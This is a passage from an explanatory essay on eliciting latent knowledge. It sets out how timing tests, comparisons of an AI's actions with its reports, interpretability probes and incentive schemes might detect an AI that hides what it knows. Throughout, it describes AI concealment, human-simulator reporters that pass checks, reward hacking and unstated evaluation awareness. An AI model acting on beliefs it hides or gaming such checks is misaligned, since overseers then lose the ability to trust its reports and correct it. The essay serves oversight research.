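A confirmed lead is useful for ELK because it separates a direct translator from a human simulator, which ordinary training cases never do. On 4 March the engineers would have answered 30, but by 25 March they know the answer was 22. If they then grade the answer the AI gave on 4 March, a direct translator gets it right and a human simulator gets it wrong.

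Christiano and colleagues look for such cases in another way, by having one person secretly operate the vault and try to fool a second person, who watches the footage. The operator might think of three weaknesses in the camera's software and exploit one of them, while the watcher checks for three others and concludes that all is well. The operator knows what happened and can supply the correct label, so a reporter that imitates the watcher is penalized.

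A reporter can still pass this test without being honest. It could imitate an ideal watcher who checks for every weakness that any person could think of. That reporter fails only when the tampering exploits something outside human understanding, such as an unknown property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. Hindsight has the same weakness because it covers only what the engineers eventually discover. A reporter that simulates their future discoveries would answer correctly about all of them, but would never report a crack that the engineers were never going to find. The theorem applies if the evaluator is wrong in even one situation, so reducing the number of such situations doesn't avoid it.

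Better-informed overseers would shrink the set further. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI assistants to speed up human science until people understand whatever the vault AI understands. But they object that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than any process that also explains it. For example, training a network to predict how a protein folds could take much less computation than training one that can explain why. Overseers with as much computation as the AI's developers could then always understand less than the AI does.

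New sensors help more directly. A follow-up post from the Alignment Research Center describes the hope that extra sensors or experiments, which an AI could help design, would let overseers notice covert tampering, though it also gives counterexamples to approaches based on this hope. For a timing test, a new sensor can let overseers eventually learn something they would otherwise never have learned. If the owners put a scale under the pedestal in June and find that the diamond is gone, they can check the log to see what the AI was reporting in March. Christiano and colleagues would still rather not depend on this, because it leaves people adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

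### Comparing an AI's actions with its reports

The most useful application of timing tests to ELK compares a record of what the AI reports with a record of what it does, and leaves out the overseers' beliefs. If the AI reroutes heavy lorries from 4 March but doesn't lower its estimate until 25 March, it may have acted for three weeks on something it hadn't reported. We know this can happen because Cywiński and colleagues trained models that used facts while denying that they knew them.

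The authority first has to work out what belief an action implies. Suppose the AI's job is to minimise expected costs, a detour costs £4,000 a day, and a collapse would cost £40 million. If $p$ is the AI's probability that the bridge will collapse that day without the detour, and the detour removes the risk, rerouting the lorries makes sense when

$$p \times 40{,}000{,}000 > 4{,}000, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

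If the AI's reports imply a chance of one in a million, its routing implies at least a hundred times that. The authority can narrow the range by changing the cost of the detour. An AI that reroutes at £6,000 a day but not at £8,000 is acting on a probability between 1.5 and 2 in 10,000.

The calculation depends on the AI weighing costs as instructed. An AI that is merely overcautious would also reroute lorries, so the authority needs to know how the AI routes them when a bridge is certainly sound.

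This comparison is useful because one AI produces both series. If the same copy gives its estimate immediately before each routing decision, with access to the same documents, it can't have seen more or read faster when acting than when reporting. That rules out two of the explanations that make a lead over the engineers hard to interpret. A gap between the two series could still reflect random variation between answers, some other reason for the action, or reasoning that the AI does only when it plans a route. But it could also reflect a belief the AI uses and doesn't report, which is the problem ELK addresses.

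Without that care, the earlier limits apply in full. Suppose the routing software reads the sensors every day, while the reporting software gets a summary five days later. An AI that deliberately kept quiet for five days would produce the same two series, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish concealment from slow reporting. Hidden common causes also remain a problem. Roadworks might divert the lorries on Monday, and the workmen might find corrosion on Friday. If the AI then lowered its estimate, its actions would have changed before the estimate did, even though it had nothing to hide.

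In the worst case of concealment, the AI reroutes the lorries but goes on reporting 30 years indefinitely, so there is no lag to measure. The authority should therefore also set an alarm for the size of the gap between the estimate implied by the AI's actions and the estimate it reports, whichever moves first.

An AI's actions reveal a belief only if the belief matters to its aims. The vault AI chooses actions for the footage they will produce, so it may behave the same way whether or not the diamond is there. Its plans are also too complicated for people to follow, so it is hard to tell what they imply about its beliefs.

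Predictions can help where actions don't. Christiano and colleagues regard it as most likely that a model knows its answer is wrong when it correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. The engineers could ask the AI to predict next month's strain readings as well as the bridge's remaining life. If its predictions fit a cracked deck and turn out to be right, while its report still gives a sound bridge 30 years, they have good evidence of a hidden belief and needn't guess how the AI weighs costs. An AI could hide the crack by making worse predictions, but the engineers might then notice the loss of accuracy. (In the vault, the owners would need predictions about something the tampering doesn't control.)

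### Knowing that the AI knows something

A gap between actions and reports shows at most that the AI has some relevant belief, and roughly when the AI acquired it. The log doesn't contain the reason for the AI's actions. Details of those actions can narrow the possibilities, for instance if the AI keeps lorries out of the north lane only, but the engineers would still have to find the crack themselves or get the AI to describe it.

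For some decisions, detection is enough. The vault's owners can reject any plan after which the AI would report that the diamond is gone, even if they don't understand how the theft works. Similarly, an authority can impose a temporary weight limit on a bridge because an AI's actions and reports disagree, but it has to know what is wrong with the bridge to repair it.

### Overseers who know at least as much

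Paul Christiano has also proposed a standard for when overseers are well enough informed, which he calls ascription universality. The overseer answers questions, possibly with a lot of AI help, and the beliefs stated in those answers must be at least as good as any that someone could reasonably attribute to the system under inspection. Someone might attribute beliefs to the system based on its answers, on actions that would make sense if it held them, or on how its behaviour depends on facts about the world.

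The definition uses a third person's expectations, $\mathbb{E}$. For every bounded quantity $X$, and every sufficiently simple fact $\Phi$ about the overseer's beliefs $O$ and the system's beliefs $A$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,X \mid \Phi(O, A)\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,O(X) \mid \Phi(O, A)\,]$$

So if this person learns that the overseer expects 30 years and the AI expects 22, she should still expect 30.

The encompassing test checks a small part of this condition. If the AI's forecast should get a weight of 0.35 when combined with the engineers', as in the earlier example, the engineers don't meet the condition, because anyone who knew both forecasts should move partway towards the AI's. Clear evidence of a positive weight for even one quantity is enough to reject the claim that the engineers know at least as much as the AI. A weight of zero for the crack's length proves little, because the condition covers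 every quantity, including those nobody will ever measure.

The condition also covers beliefs inferred from actions. Engineers who match everything the AI reports about the bridge still don't meet it if the AI's routing depends on a crack they don't know about. But if they already know everything that matters to the AI's behaviour, they don't need its reports to be honest. Christiano places his hope in procedures such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. He doesn't expect the existing proposals to meet the condition without further ideas.

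### Other ways of getting at what an AI knows

Researchers have several other approaches to the problem, and they ask for different things from overseers:

| Method | What overseers need | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Timing tests | Dated estimates and actions, a public record and, ideally, outcomes | The date and size of a possible advantage |
| Reading internal activity | Access to the model's internals and tools to interpret them | A warning, or a description of what the model is representing |
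| Training under graded oversight | Control over training and an honest description of each evaluator | Answers that may suit a better evaluator than any in training |
| Paying for information | A budget and someone who can judge what the AI discloses | The information itself |

Internal activity is the most direct source of evidence about what a model knows, because a belief can show up there even if it never affects a report. Some tools only detect signals in this activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes, which are detectors that respond to a signal accompanying reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Such a probe can warn overseers that a model is cheating, but they may still need to find out how.

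Other tools are meant to recover the content. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe a piece of its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Good descriptions make the reconstruction more accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Timing tests on the model's reports couldn't have found that belief. However, the method doesn't reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers had to check their findings by independent means.

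These tools are becoming more important because models are writing down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

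Timing tests don't need written reasoning, so this trend weakens them less. They also have an advantage when the knowledge lies in the training process. If a developer replaced a deceptive AI with an enormous table of the answers and actions it would have chosen, the table would do no reasoning, and its internal activity would contain no hidden belief to read. But its lorries would still avoid the bridge while its reports gave 30 years. In more ordinary cases, the two methods work well together. Lindsey notes that Anthropic's investigations of misconduct often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Investigators can use a dated log to find which day to examine.

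Training under graded oversight is meant to make the AI honest in the first place. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tell the model during training how good the feedback on each example is. When they deploy it, they describe a better evaluator than any it had in training. In one experiment, the model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. The labels described how easily the evaluator could be talked into accepting a wrong sum, and the most gullible evaluators rewarded agreeing with the user more than being right. The researchers then tested the model with a label describing an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all.

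The model accepted 22 percent of wrong sums, compared with 48 percent for a model trained on the same rewards without labels. Its accuracy rose from 52 to 74 percent. But the results varied a lot between runs, and the method clearly worked in only six of nine. In a second experiment, on political even-handedness, the labels raised the score from 50 to 65 percent after training on slanted articles. The original model had scored 82 percent before this training.

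The theorem still applies here if developers choose between models only by their behaviour, since training scores don't determine how a model will respond to an evaluator absent from its training. The addition test also used a stricter evaluator rather than a better-informed one, because everyone involved could do the sums. Confirmed leads could make a more relevant test. Developers could label answers as graded the same day, after three weeks or after a year, and then ask for answers that would satisfy an evaluator who eventually learns everything.

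Overseers could also pay an AI for what it discloses, as a buyer pays a better-informed seller. But the buyer has to judge the information using only what the seller has told her. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which an event has a 10 percent chance. A striking claim raises the buyer's estimate to 40 percent, and further context lowers it to 20. If she values information by how much she expects it to improve her score on a standard logarithmic measure, the claim alone looks worth 0.31 and the claim with its context only 0.04, so a seller who wants the larger payment leaves out the context.

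Their remedy for training AI systems is to let further copies of the AI add information until no copy can gain reward by adding more, and then to reward each copy for how much it contributed, given everything disclosed. A misleading claim then loses its reward once another copy supplies the context. In the equilibrium they derive, the first copy therefore chooses information that no other copy can gain reward by challenging.

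This can still suppress the truth if defending it takes too much work. Suppose an AI has correctly found a fatigue crack in the bridge. A second copy can easily object that the strain gauges drift in hot weather, and answering that objection would take more analysis than the decision justifies. The first copy will then say nothing about the crack. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge this problem and hope to find a limit on the losses such silence can cause.

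Friedl and colleagues see a more basic difference between payment and ELK. Payment gives an AI with fixed aims a reason to disclose something in a particular transaction, whereas ELK requires an AI that answers honestly without payment. An authority might be satisfied with a paid answer about one bridge, but it would need to keep paying for answers and judging them.

### A cheap screen that can reassure falsely

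Once the log exists, an analyst can run timing tests with little effort on hundreds of AI systems, including ones whose makers won't allow access to the internals. The tests can reveal knowledge that an honest AI has but nobody thought to ask about, and they can expose an AI that acts on information before reporting it. The analyst can then use more laborious methods on only a few systems and dates.

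The argument against them is that people will treat a clean result as good news. Suppose one AI in a hundred is a human simulator, which never leads and so always passes. Suppose 90 percent of the other systems also pass. Out of 10,000 systems, 100 simulators and 8,910 others pass, so the share of simulators among those that pass is

$$\frac{100}{100 + 8{,}910} = 1.1\%$$

Passing the test makes it slightly more likely that the AI is a simulator, because the test rules out some of the systems that openly report what they know. Comparing the AI's actions with its reports would lower that probability if some simulators act on knowledge they hide, but not if their actions match their reports.

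An authority should investigate if an AI is ahead of its overseers or its actions don't match its reports, but should never cut back other checks because a log shows neither. It should also keep these tests out of training. The Alignment Research Center rejected rewarding reporters for more varied answers, because a reporter could earn the reward by choosing at random among the stories that fit the footage. Rewarding an AI for leading its overseers would similarly favour forward-looking simulators. Penalising gaps between actions and reports could teach an AI to keep sending lorries over a bridge that it believes is cracked but reports as sound.
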